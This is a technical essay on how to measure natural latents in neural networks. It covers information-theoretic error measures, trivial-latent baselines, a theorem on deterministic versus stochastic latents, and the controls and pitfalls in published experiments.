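Sliced mutual information avoids high dimensions by projecting X and Y each onto a random direction, measuring the mutual information between the two projections, and averaging over many such pairs of directions. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, and estimating it takes far fewer samples than estimating ordinary mutual information. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) show in *Curse of Slicing* that it is a poor measure of how strong a dependence is.

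Suppose each half of a layer has 256 independent, normally distributed neurons, and each neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with its partner in the other half. By the formulas for normal variables, the halves share 307 bits, but the sliced value is only about 0.002 bits because two random directions almost never line up. As the halves become identical, the true value goes to infinity, but the sliced value rises only to about 0.003 bits. If instead all the neurons in each half repeat one number, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, the true value drops to 1.2 bits while the sliced value rises to the same amount.

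The sliced measure would fail badly in a mediation test, because a constant latent leaves all 307 bits unexplained, yet its error would look like zero. The measure can also be infinite. This happens when both halves repeat exactly the same continuous number, because every direction in one half then determines every direction in the other. Choosing the best directions instead of random ones helps somewhat, but for normal variables it still counts only the few strongest correlations.

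### Loss in prediction or behaviour

While looking for a way around the counterexamples, Wentworth suggested stating errors only in terms of predictions about the observables. One would average Λ out of the approximate distribution and compare the result with the true P[X], rather than comparing joint distributions of X and Λ. This is appealing because two agents share their predictions but not their internal variables.

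Replies under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* raised two objections. Redrawing Λ from X1 doesn't change the observables, so the redundancy error would be zero for every latent, and Wentworth agreed that this form doesn't work for redundancy. For mediation, averaging over Λ can hide errors that matter once an agent knows Λ. If Λ records whether two independent coin flips match, the ordinary mediation error is 1 bit. Averaging over Λ makes the flips independent again, so the new error is zero.

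Loss in a network's behaviour is more promising. Model stitching feeds one network's activations, through a small trained adapter, into the later layers of another network. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that the extra loss after stitching equals a conditional usable information, if the allowed predictors are the second network's own later layers with or without an adapter in front. Their definition of functional similarity between representations Z1 and Z2, for a task Y, is

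I(Z2;Y|Z1) = I(Z1;Y|Z2) = 0.

If Y is the latent and the two networks' activations are the observables, this is the stochastic redundancy condition, so stitching already measures redundancy between networks in units of task loss. Stitching has to work in both directions, because a layer's input can always stand in for its output, but often not the reverse. The result also depends on the adapter, since representations that look different through a rigid adapter can be equivalent through a more flexible one.

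Stitching doesn't test mediation, because two networks that agree about a label can also share much other information. If the latent has few values, a researcher could take two inputs with the same Λ, swap their X2 activations, and measure in bits how much the output probabilities change. A small change would mean that the remaining dependence has little effect on the network's output. But a network that ignores X2 would pass this test with any latent, including a constant, so the researcher also has to report the score for a constant latent.

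### The case for keeping the KL divergence

Lorell called the Jensen-Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc and was unsure whether to adopt it everywhere. A commenter on the post objected to choosing a measure for its convenient properties, arguing that the KL divergence should be asymmetric because it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one. Anyone who wants it to be symmetric, the commenter said, is probably using the wrong tool. Another commenter asked what this means for subjective probabilities, where no distribution is the true one. In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, the two agents have already converged on the same predictions, so their shared distribution can serve as the true one.

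Another reply argued from the purpose of natural latents, which is to explain which concepts different minds will arrive at. A mind that has to compress and predict its surroundings should prefer models that encode them in fewer bits. On this view, a large KL error is a reason to expect that a mind won't use the latent, while a Jensen-Shannon error can't be interpreted this way. That seems right to me for the theory, but it's less clear that trained networks are penalized for coding errors in their internal variables, as opposed to errors in their outputs.

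Extra code length also adds up across inputs. A latent that adds 0.1 bits per input adds 100 bits over a thousand independent inputs, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the same distributions levels off at 1 bit. A researcher can at least recognize an infinite KL error as a sign that the latent needs a resolution before anyone can score it, while a Jensen-Shannon error of 1 bit looks like an ordinary bad result.

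## How small an error must be to mean anything

An error of 0.05 bits means little if two observables share only 0.05 bits of information, because a constant latent has the same error. Whether a measured error means anything depends on how much information the observables share and on the lowest error any latent could achieve.

### The score of a trivial latent

The trivial latents, a constant and a copy of either observable, exist for every distribution, and each has only one nonzero error. As Alfred and Jeremy point out, the best of them has an error of

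min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

This minimum is the trivial score, and a candidate latent has to score well below it.

The trivial score can be very small. In *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 copies it, except that 1% of the time a fresh flip replaces the copy. The original flip would be an exact natural latent without these replacements, but with them none exists, even though X1 and X2 still share 0.955 bits. A copy of X1 has an error of 0.045 bits, so a researcher who accepted any latent with an error below 0.05 bits would count that copy as a discovery.

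The trivial score can also be very large, even when a perfect latent exists. A commenter on Alfred and Jeremy's post gave the example of two random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent. But the strings share k bits, and each leaves k bits of the other unknown, so the trivial score is k. With k = 100, a latent that records only 50 of the shared bits has an error of 50 bits, which is half the trivial score even though the latent omits half of the shared bits.

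For trivial latents, the largest error equals the total of all three errors. For other latents, the two can differ considerably. Suppose two neurons are each on for half the inputs and agree on 89% of them. They share 0.50 bits of information, and each leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the trivial score is 0.50. A latent that records whether both are on has two redundancy errors of 0.25 bits and a mediation error of 0.01. Its largest error is half the trivial score, but its total is slightly above that score, because the latent has only spread the error over two conditions. Similarly, the sign of the noisy average has a largest error of 0.39 bits, below the 0.74 for a constant, but a total of 1.05. The total is the better number to compare because it is harder to improve by accident.

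No other deterministic latent would do better on these two neurons. Their four joint states form a ring in which neighbouring states differ in only one neuron. Any label that isn't constant changes at least twice around the ring, and each change adds 0.25 bits of redundancy error, so the total is at least 0.50 bits, the same as for a copy. A single on/off neuron on each side is therefore too little to test, at least when both are on half the time.

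### Noise puts a floor under every latent

Noise in the observables limits how far even the best latent can get below the trivial score. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, works out this limit for two normal variables, using the stochastic version of redundancy. It starts from an identity that holds for any distribution:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

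The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. On the right, the first two terms give the information the latent carries about the observables in excess of what they share, and the last term is the mediation error. A perfect mediator has zero mediation error, so its redundancy errors add up to exactly this excess. In 1975 Aaron Wyner studied the least information that a perfect mediator can carry about the observables, which is usually more than they share.

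For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the simplest perfect mediator has an excess of log₂(1+ρ) bits. Each redundancy error is half of that, so it approaches half a bit as the observables become more alike. It drops to zero only at ρ = 1, where either observable can serve as the latent. The same half bit appears in the post's example of a biased die that two people each roll many times, as in the earlier example of measurements split into two large groups.

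Accepting some mediation error helps a lot at first. If the observables still have correlation r once Λ is known, the mediation error is −½ log₂(1−r²), and no latent can have both redundancy errors below

½ log₂[(1+ρ)/(1+r)].

At ρ = 0.8, accepting 0.05 bits of mediation error lowers the redundancy error from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. Setting r = ρ/(1+ρ) makes all three errors equal, which minimizes the largest of them. The table gives the errors in bits, calculated from these formulas.

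| Correlation ρ | Error of a constant | Lowest possible largest error | Lowest possible total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

At correlations up to 0.5, no latent has a lower total error than a constant. Alfred and Jeremy found the same threshold numerically for two fair bits, where a correlation of 0.5 means the bits agree 75% of the time. Weakly related observables are therefore poor candidates for finding natural latents. When observables are strongly related, the gap in total error between a constant and the best possible latent is much larger.

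The last row also explains a result from the test with added noise. Two neurons held exactly the same flower height, but the height still had errors of about 0.21 bits. No other latent could have done better, because the noise had turned the observables into a highly correlated normal pair.

The smallest possible error grows with the number of neurons. According to the *Introduction* to the same series of posts, when the observables have many correlated parts, the best latent reduces every strong correlation to the same level and ignores the weak ones. For the two 256-neuron halves that share 307 bits, the best possible latent has a largest error of about 47 bits, so an error of 50 bits would be excellent here, though far too large for a single pair.

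Real activations aren't normally distributed, and there is no comparable formula for the general case. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) shows that finding even the floor for perfect mediators is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. A researcher can always estimate a constant's score, but often won't know how close a candidate comes to the best possible score.

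### From a noisy latent to a usable label

The floor above concerns the stochastic version, which is easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that one can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Each of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

But such a latent may not give anybody a usable label. A commenter on that post imagined a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples depending on the temperature. The temperature explains why the two go together, and once we have looked at the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but we still don't know what the temperature is. Wentworth replied that the deterministic latent would be roughly whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, which works only if goose pimples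 appear at about the same temperature.

The guarantee is also weaker for stochastic latents. Two such latents can each contain their own noise, so neither has to determine the other. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the older theorem for this case, with the added assumption that the two latents are independent given the observables. The restated theorem covers only the information the latents provide about the observables.

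It would therefore be useful to know that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They announced one that August, with the deterministic latent's errors at most about nine times the stochastic latent's, but it relied on the false resampling lemma.

After finding the flaw, Alfred and Jeremy searched numerically for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. For pairs of binary variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. The worst case was the pair of neurons that agree 89% of the time, where a copy or a constant has a total error of 0.50 bits and the best stochastic latent has about 0.275. With three values per variable, the largest ratios they trusted were around 1.79. They took this as moderately strong evidence that the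 conjecture was true, but had no good leads for a proof.

Lorell posted a proof in August 2026, after about a month of working with language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Someone else had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, and the proof also settles that version.

The theorem says that there is a universal constant C with the following property. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ = f(X1,X2) such that, for every latent Λ,

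I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

The constant doesn't depend on how many values the observables have. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Others, also using AI models, lowered this to 698 and then to 96. One of them also proved that C can't be below about 1.948, so the ratios from the binary searches were not quite the worst case. Another proof covers any number of observables, under both strong and weak redundancy, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

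The theorem does not cover continuous activations, although it applies to their rounded values. The *Introduction* to the series on normal variables claims a similar result for such variables, again with deterministic errors at most proportional to the stochastic ones.

#### What 0.01 bits guarantees

Suppose a researcher measures three stochastic errors that add up to 0.01 bits. The table shows the theorem's resulting bound for the deterministic latent, and how small the stochastic total would have to be for that bound to be 0.1 bits.

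| Constant C | Deterministic total guaranteed by 0.01 bits | Stochastic total needed for 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 (first proof) | 17.7 bits | 0.00006 bits |
| 698 | 7.0 bits | 0.00014 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 1.948 (lowest value possible) | 0.02 bits | 0.05 bits |

If the three errors total 0.01 bits, the guarantee at C = 96 is 0.96 bits. If each error is 0.01 bits, the guarantee is 2.88 bits. Either guarantee is informative only if it is below the trivial score. When two observables share 0.9 bits, a constant latent already has an error of 0.9 bits, so even the 0.96-bit guarantee adds nothing.

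Very few measurements could reach the required precision. If the observables and the latent have 16 values each, it takes about 2.6 million samples to bring the bias of an uncorrected count down to 0.001 bits. The theorem also doesn't identify Γ, and Lorell would like a constructive proof that shows how to build it.

For now, a researcher with a discrete candidate is better off measuring its deterministic errors directly, because held-out predictions give upper bounds on H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) without the theorem's factor of 96. If that factor falls to 2 or 3, the theorem will become much more useful, because a small stochastic error would then be reason enough to look for a discrete label.

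#### Why the theorem adds the errors together

A neater version of the theorem, in which only the redundancy errors grow and Γ mediates at least as well as Λ, is false. A commenter posted a counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5.

The two neurons that agree 89% of the time show this. If Λ copies X1 on a random 1% of inputs and stays blank on the rest, its mediation error is 99% of 0.50 bits, or 0.495 bits, and its redundancy errors are 0.005 bits and zero. A deterministic latent with a mediation error no larger than this cannot be constant, because a constant's mediation error is 0.50 bits. By the argument about the ring of states, the redundancy errors of any other deterministic latent add up to at least 0.50 bits, a hundred times Λ's total. If Λ copies X1 on only 0.1% of inputs, the factor is a thousand, and it grows without limit as that fraction shrinks.

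The failure disappears if we allow Γ even 0.005 bits more mediation error, because a constant then qualifies. An experiment is unlikely to distinguish 0.495 from 0.50 bits. But a tiny redundancy error means little by itself. In this example, Λ's is tiny only because Λ is blank nearly all the time, and its total error is 0.50 bits, no better than a constant's.

### When two distributions differ slightly

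All these scores refer to a single distribution, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables. But a network matches its data only approximately, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that this mismatch can matter a great deal.

In its example, X1 and X2 are million-bit strings, the input and output of a communication channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that X2 equals X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that X2 is independent of X1. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

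For Alice, X1 is very nearly a natural latent. Its only error is the uncertainty about X1 given X2, which is a million bits with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than a billionth of a bit on average. For Bob, a constant is also very nearly a natural latent, since its mediation error is below a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the observables while Bob's contains none, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Longer strings make this difference in information as large as we like, so the divergence alone can't bound how much two natural latents differ.

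Both latents here are trivial, a copy and a constant, but requiring nontrivial latents wouldn't remove the problem. If we add a million independent bits to each string, as in the shared-bits example, copying X1 no longer works for Alice. The million bits she expects the strings to share are then a nontrivial natural latent for her, but Bob still has no use for them.

A divergence of fifty bits is small only in comparison with a million bits. Looking at the two strings would almost certainly show who is right, and *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. A reader of the original post doubted that the result was a defect, since a short but decisive piece of evidence can rightly change which concepts a person uses.

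The post considers several repairs, including measuring closeness differently and defining natural latents over a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. Another repair uses the latents that come from redrawing each observable given the others. In the example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in what they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The post proves a general bound for these latents but calls it mediocre, partly because it grows with the number of observables. Wentworth has also said that a version of the theory based on the shortest programs that generate the data avoids the problem. Nobody can compute those program lengths in general, so that version doesn't lead to a measurement.

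A divergence of 50 bits is realistic for a language model. If its average loss is 0.05 bits per token above the lowest possible, the divergence reaches 50 bits after 1,000 tokens. The two halves of a long document could then have different natural latents under the model and under the data, even though the model predicts almost every token well. They won't necessarily, because the counterexample works only if the two distributions disagree about whether the halves are related at all.

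A latent's errors can differ a lot between the data and a model even when the divergence between the two is far below one bit. Suppose that in the data, two strings of 2,000 bits always share their first 1,000, while a model gives a 1% probability to the strings being independent. Encoding the data with the model takes only 0.015 extra bits per pair. Let Λ be the first half of X1. Its errors are all zero on the data, but on strings that the model generates, its redundancy error from X2 is about 10 bits. Under any fixed limit of a few bits, Λ would pass on the data and fail on the model's output. Λ is an excellent latent on both when its errors are compared with the trivial score, which is about 990 bits under the model.

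## What has been measured so far and which controls a test needs

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions on a trained network, though some studies cover parts of the problem. One researcher scored features of small language models by how efficiently they describe what the words in a text share. Others looked for groups of neurons that carry the same information, or measured how much pairs of attention heads overlap. None of these measurements is a mediation or redundancy error, but the studies show which choices change the outcome, and one of them is probably affected by the sample-number trap.

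One direct test, proposed by a reader of an early post on the theory, is to train a network to output a latent for inputs such as cat pictures, with a penalty for any dependence the latent leaves between parts of the input. One could then compare that latent with what other networks learn. But the penalty is the mediation error, so training would need a reliable estimate of it at every step. With an unreliable estimate, training would drift towards latents whose error the estimator understates.

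### Scoring features by condensation

Condensation is a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025. In this theory, a concept is a piece of information together with a scope, which is the set of observables it is about. The main theorem is that any two sufficiently good ways of dividing data into concepts roughly agree, which resembles the theorem about natural latents.

Suppose a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen by its own fair coin from two words on that topic. The topic is an exact natural latent, because any single word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. The first two words together contain 3 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice within it. If we store the raw words, we have to read 4 bits to recover those two, because each word includes the topic. If we store the topic once,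 filed under all three words, we only have to read 3. If we file it under the second and third words only, the first word needs its own copy and we have to read 4 again. The condensation score combines the excess bits for every set of words we might want to recover.

A 2026 forum post computed this score for features of a small 4-layer transformer and of GPT-2 small, apparently for the first time. The experiment ran 50,000 short texts through a model and recorded the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) at the last token. Directions in that vector came from three sources: a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions of which only a few are active for any one input; principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most; and random directions, as a control. A threshold turned each direction into an on/off feature, whose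 scope was the set of token positions it was correlated with.

| Data | What the positions share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight numbers generated from seven hidden flags | Yes/no flags, each "yes" 15% of the time | The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true flags; the other methods fell well short |
| Eight-word openings of children's stories | Stock phrases | Sparse autoencoder first, principal components second, random directions last, with smaller gaps |
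| Five random words, then the first one again | Which of 50 words came first | Principal components beat the sparse autoencoder |
| Random web text, templates with independent slots, two-digit sums | Nothing the method could find | All methods within about 0.1 bits of storing the raw tokens |

The third row tests induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. GPT-2 small completes the pattern correctly 75% of the time. The sparse autoencoder did worse because its best features each stood for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits. Four features that are each on for one word together provide only about 0.56 bits, whereas four that are each on for 20% of the words can provide up to 2.9 bits. The gap between the methods shrank with a pool of 8 words. So the result depends on whether the features match the form of the shared information, even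 when the network has clearly learned that information.

The threshold also mattered. The author reports being misled for a while by a fixed one, then trying many thresholds and reporting each method's best score. On the planted data the best threshold was 15%, the true rate of the flags, which is encouraging. But choosing the best score on the same data used for the reported result favours methods whose scores fluctuate. It would be safer to choose the threshold on half of the texts and compute the score on the other half. The pipeline involved about a dozen other choices. The ranking of the methods stayed the same for all the choices the author varied, but the sizes of the gaps between them were less stable.

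The design has strengths as a test of natural latents. Its observables are parts of the input and its latents have two values, so the redundancy errors would be finite. But the score doesn't separate mediation from redundancy, and correlation with a token is a much weaker condition than redundancy. For example, the top feature on the stories fires on "once upon a time there was a". Its scope includes the seventh word, but someone who saw only an "a" in that position could hardly tell how the story began. The author acknowledges not having tested the theorem itself, and suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same scopes.

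### Jacobians of image generators

Wentworth described some informal checks in a comment thread. The first, on an MNIST classifier, gave no useful result because a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects. The second used networks that generate images from a vector of numbers. The Jacobian of such a network is the matrix of how much each pixel changes when each number in the vector changes slightly. Its singular value decomposition finds the directions in which a small change to the vector changes the image a lot and the directions in which it hardly changes the image.

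Wentworth took two separately trained generators, found input vectors for which they produced roughly the same image, and compared their Jacobians. The generators roughly agreed on which small changes to the image were possible. Wentworth then computed the Jacobian for separate chunks of one image. If natural latents exist, chunks that don't touch should depend strongly on the same few directions in the input vector and, apart from those, on different ones. Wentworth reported that this prediction was basically correct, but called the work "rough heuristic testing" and gave no numbers.

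This is probably the closest anyone has come to checking both conditions on one network. The dependence on the same few directions corresponds to redundancy, and the lack of other shared directions corresponds to mediation. The observables are parts of an image, and the distribution is the network's own. But a Jacobian describes only tiny changes around a single image. It also doesn't determine what counts as strong dependence, so that cut-off is another choice of resolution.

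### Groups of neurons that repeat each other

Measurements of redundancy within a layer are much more reliable. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept a random group of neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. They did this for 500 random groups of each size.

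Above a certain size, each group of neurons behaved like a copy of the whole layer. The threshold was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd from even MNIST digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar photograph dataset with 100 classes. Groups this large classified almost all the training images correctly. As they grew further, the gap between their test error and its limit shrank in proportion to one over the square root of their size, as the error of an average does with more independent measurements. A linear fit from one group also reconstructed the entire layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones and describe them as carrying the same information plus independent noise.

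Two clones, taken as the observables, have the same structure as the repeated measurements of θ. The shared features would mediate between the clones, and either clone would give a good estimate of them, so wide, well-trained classifiers are a promising place to look for natural latents. But the redundancy errors may not be small. Doimo and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 representation has about 12 dimensions. If those were 12 independent normal features, a perfect mediator would have redundancy errors of up to half a bit per feature, or about 6 bits from each clone, and only a coarser latent could do better.

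A good linear fit does not limit the mediation error either. Fit quality is weighted by variance, so a fit can explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss a feature that accounts for the other 0.1%. Weak correlations also add up. If two groups of 256 normally distributed neurons are independent within each group, and every pair across the groups has a correlation of 0.02 with a random sign, the groups share about 20 bits of information.

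The clones appeared only with weight decay and only when training continued until the network made no errors on its training data. A network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and it had no clones even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. Whether two halves of a layer share a natural latent may therefore depend on how much spare capacity the network has, and a negative result on one network wouldn't rule out a shared latent in a wider one.

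### Redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition splits what two variables reveal about a target into four parts. Redundancy is what either variable gives alone, each variable may also have unique information, and synergy is what only the two together provide. With the latent as the target, these parts are closely related to the two conditions. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* notes that

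I(Λ;X1|X2) = unique information of X1 + synergy,

so the stochastic redundancy error is zero only if both terms are. From the same definitions it follows that

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − redundancy + synergy.

For a natural latent, then, the redundancy equals everything the observables share, and the other parts vanish.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the four parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that some of the requirements behind rival measures contradict each other and that no measure is best in all cases. A common choice sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X1;Λ) and I(X2;Λ). Suppose X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and Λ records both. Each flip gives 1 bit about Λ, so by this measure the redundancy is 1 bit, although the flips share no information. The two errors don't depend on the choice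 of measure, because the disagreements cancel in the sums above, so someone testing for natural latents can compute the errors directly without the decomposition.

Published decompositions of networks use other targets. Ehrlich and colleagues used the class label, in quantized MNIST classifiers that averaged 95.1% accuracy on test images over 20 runs. They analysed the full training set, so their numbers are exact for that set. A label is also a valid candidate latent, so an easy first experiment would be to compute both errors from the same recordings, for single neurons or small groups.

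In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They recorded how strongly each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text, responded while the model wrote 100 tokens. They then measured what information pairs of heads carried about their own next values. For DeepSeek, they used larger modules called experts instead of heads. Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant.

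Two of their controls are worth copying. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the earliest steps and formed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads did. The resolution is very coarse, however, because the group reduced each head's output to its length, a single number per token, and reported ranks instead of bits. Two heads whose outputs always have the same length could count as redundant even if those outputs point in unrelated directions.

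#### A probable artifact from 2026

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, measured redundancy between heads by counting symbols over 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each head's symbol was the sequence of tokens that received the most attention. In the first layer of BERT, an early language model, almost every pair of heads shared about 6.215 nats of information, and Bouchaffra concludes that these heads are highly redundant.

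The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.215. An estimate from counts gives exactly this value when every example has its own symbol in both heads, regardless of what the heads do. Bouchaffra attributes a slightly lower value, 6.204, to sampling noise, but counting would also give this value if four pairs of examples shared a symbol in one of the heads. In GPT-2, the reported interaction among three heads is −5.403. If two of the heads give every example its own symbol, this quantity reduces to minus the entropy of the third, and one of the three does have a lower entropy than the others.

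So we can't tell from these numbers whether the heads are redundant. Shuffling the examples of one head would have exposed the problem, because two lists of 500 distinct symbols still share ln 500 nats after a shuffle. With 1,000 examples, the value would probably have risen to about 6.9. Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores did harm its predictions less than removing 20% at random, but this practical benefit isn't evidence that the information estimates are right.

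### Starting from a known answer

Before applying an estimator to a network, a researcher should check it on a system whose mediation and redundancy errors are known, such as the 24 noisy measurements of θ. The variable that generates these measurements has a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits and a mediation error of zero. The latent constructed by resampling has a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. Wentworth and Lorell computed these values from covariance matrices, so the check confirmed their theorem but didn't test any estimator. To test one, a researcher would draw samples from the same system and check whether the estimator recovers these values.

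Splitting the measurements into two groups of twelve gives a harder and more realistic case. The mediation error of θ is still zero, each stochastic redundancy error is 0.49 bits, and a constant latent leaves 2.31 bits of dependence unexplained. An estimator has to reproduce all three numbers, because one that always returns zero would get only the first right.

The next step is to train a network on data with a planted latent. The example with two topics works well because, in the condensation post, a weighted sum of a tiny transformer's activations recovered the topic perfectly. The test also needs data with no natural latent, like the templates with independent slots. If the method detects a natural latent there, its positive results elsewhere are weak evidence.

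### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, which can easily make results misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the randomized networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was widest in the smallest model.

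Most features in the randomized networks seem to have responded to particular words. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words only in the trained networks. A measure of that range could distinguish trained networks from randomized ones, while the standard scores often couldn't.

What an untrained network shows about natural latents depends on the observables. If they are parts of a text, a latent such as the topic belongs to the text, and an untrained network may well preserve enough information to recover it. The latent is still natural, but finding it doesn't show what the network learned. If the observables are two halves of a layer, an untrained network shows how much the halves share just because they receive the same input. In both cases, the informative number is the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

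How the network is randomized also matters. Heap and colleagues compared a model's initial weights with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The matched network behaved more like the trained one, probably because its activations grew similarly from layer to layer. The matched network is the stricter baseline and also makes it easier to use the same noise scale for the trained and randomized networks.

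### Shuffles, sweeps and a second estimator

Shuffling takes little compute, and each kind of shuffle has a known correct result. The table is for a discrete latent and uses the deterministic version of the redundancy error.

| Change to the data | Correct result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle Λ among all samples | Each redundancy error rises to H(Λ), and the mediation error to that of a constant | The observables number the samples |
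| Shuffle X2 among all samples | A constant has a mediation error of zero | The estimator finds dependence where there is none |
| Shuffle X2 among samples with the same Λ | The mediation error drops to zero | Counting bias |
| Use twice as many samples | No error changes much | There are too few samples, or the samples are all unique |

The researcher should also sweep the resolution over a range fixed beforehand, from the network's numerical precision up to its tolerance for noise, and publish the whole curve, including the parts where the latent fails. The condensation study is a good reason to do this, because a single threshold had misled its careful author.

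The second estimator should fail in different ways from the first. MINE and InfoNCE are a poor pair because both underestimate mutual information when it is high. Counting and held-out prediction are a good pair for the redundancy errors of a discrete latent. Counting tends to underestimate these errors and prediction tends to overestimate them, so the true value probably lies between the two. No such pair exists for the mediation error of large observables, so the known cases matter more there.

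### A comparison that samples can certify

Mediation is hard to certify because nobody can bound I(X1;X2) from above with samples alone. But this term is the same for every latent, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For a discrete latent that is a function of the observables, the identities in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* lead to

mediation error of a constant − mediation error of Λ = H(Λ) − H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X2).

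The left side is the amount of dependence that Λ explains. On the right, H(Λ) is easy to estimate, and held-out predictions bound the other two terms from above. Samples can therefore certify that a latent explains at least a certain number of bits, though not that it explains all of them. Including the redundancy errors gives an equally simple rule: the total error of Λ is lower than a constant's exactly when

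H(Λ) > 2 × [H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)].

Suppose a feature is on for 15% of inputs, so its entropy is 0.61 bits, and a predictor given either half of a layer reaches a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits. The feature then explains at least 0.41 bits of the dependence between the halves. It passes the rule because its entropy is more than twice the sum of its two redundancy errors, which is 0.40 bits. The sign of the noisy average fails because its entropy is 1 bit and twice the sum of its errors is about 1.3 bits.

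This rule is only a minimum requirement. If the halves share 300 bits, a latent that explains 0.41 of them is far from natural. When the halves nearly determine each other, a copy of one half has a lower error than a constant, so it is a harder baseline to beat. But the rule needs only two trained predictors and a held-out dataset, and it would eliminate many candidates before anyone attempts the difficult part.

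### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

With so many choices of threshold, noise scale and estimator, some combination will probably make almost any feature look natural. The researcher therefore has to write down the observables, the candidate latent and the limits before measuring. For an on/off feature and two halves of a layer, where a constant has an error of at least 1 bit, a reasonable plan might treat the measurement as unusable if

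- either estimator misses a known error by more than 0.1 bits;
- the two estimators differ by more than 0.1 bits on the network;
- doubling the number of samples changes any error by more than 0.1 bits.

If the measurement is usable, the feature fails when its total error is more than half that of the best trivial latent, when it meets that limit only in a narrow part of the resolution range, or when it does just as well in an untrained network. The exact limits are arbitrary, but it is important to fix them early and to distinguish a failed feature from an unusable measurement, which is no evidence against the latent.

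### The choice of observables

The result of even a careful test can depend on how the system is divided into parts. *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique of Wentworth's wider research programme, raised this problem for the theory in general, and it is easy to reproduce in a network. For example, a layer might have four on/off neurons, two that always agree and two that are independent coin flips. If the layer is split into halves with one matching neuron in each, their shared value is an exact natural latent. If both matching neurons are in the same half, the halves are independent, and that value has a redundancy error of 1 bit. A layer of 512 neurons can be split into equal halves in more than 10¹⁵² ways, so someone who searched through them could probably find one that makes their preferred latent pass.

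In the condensation results on real text, story openings had shared concepts across word positions and random web text did not. The third word of a random web excerpt plays no consistent role, so word positions are poor observables there, and phrases or clauses might work better. The author therefore doesn't conclude that web text has no shared concepts.

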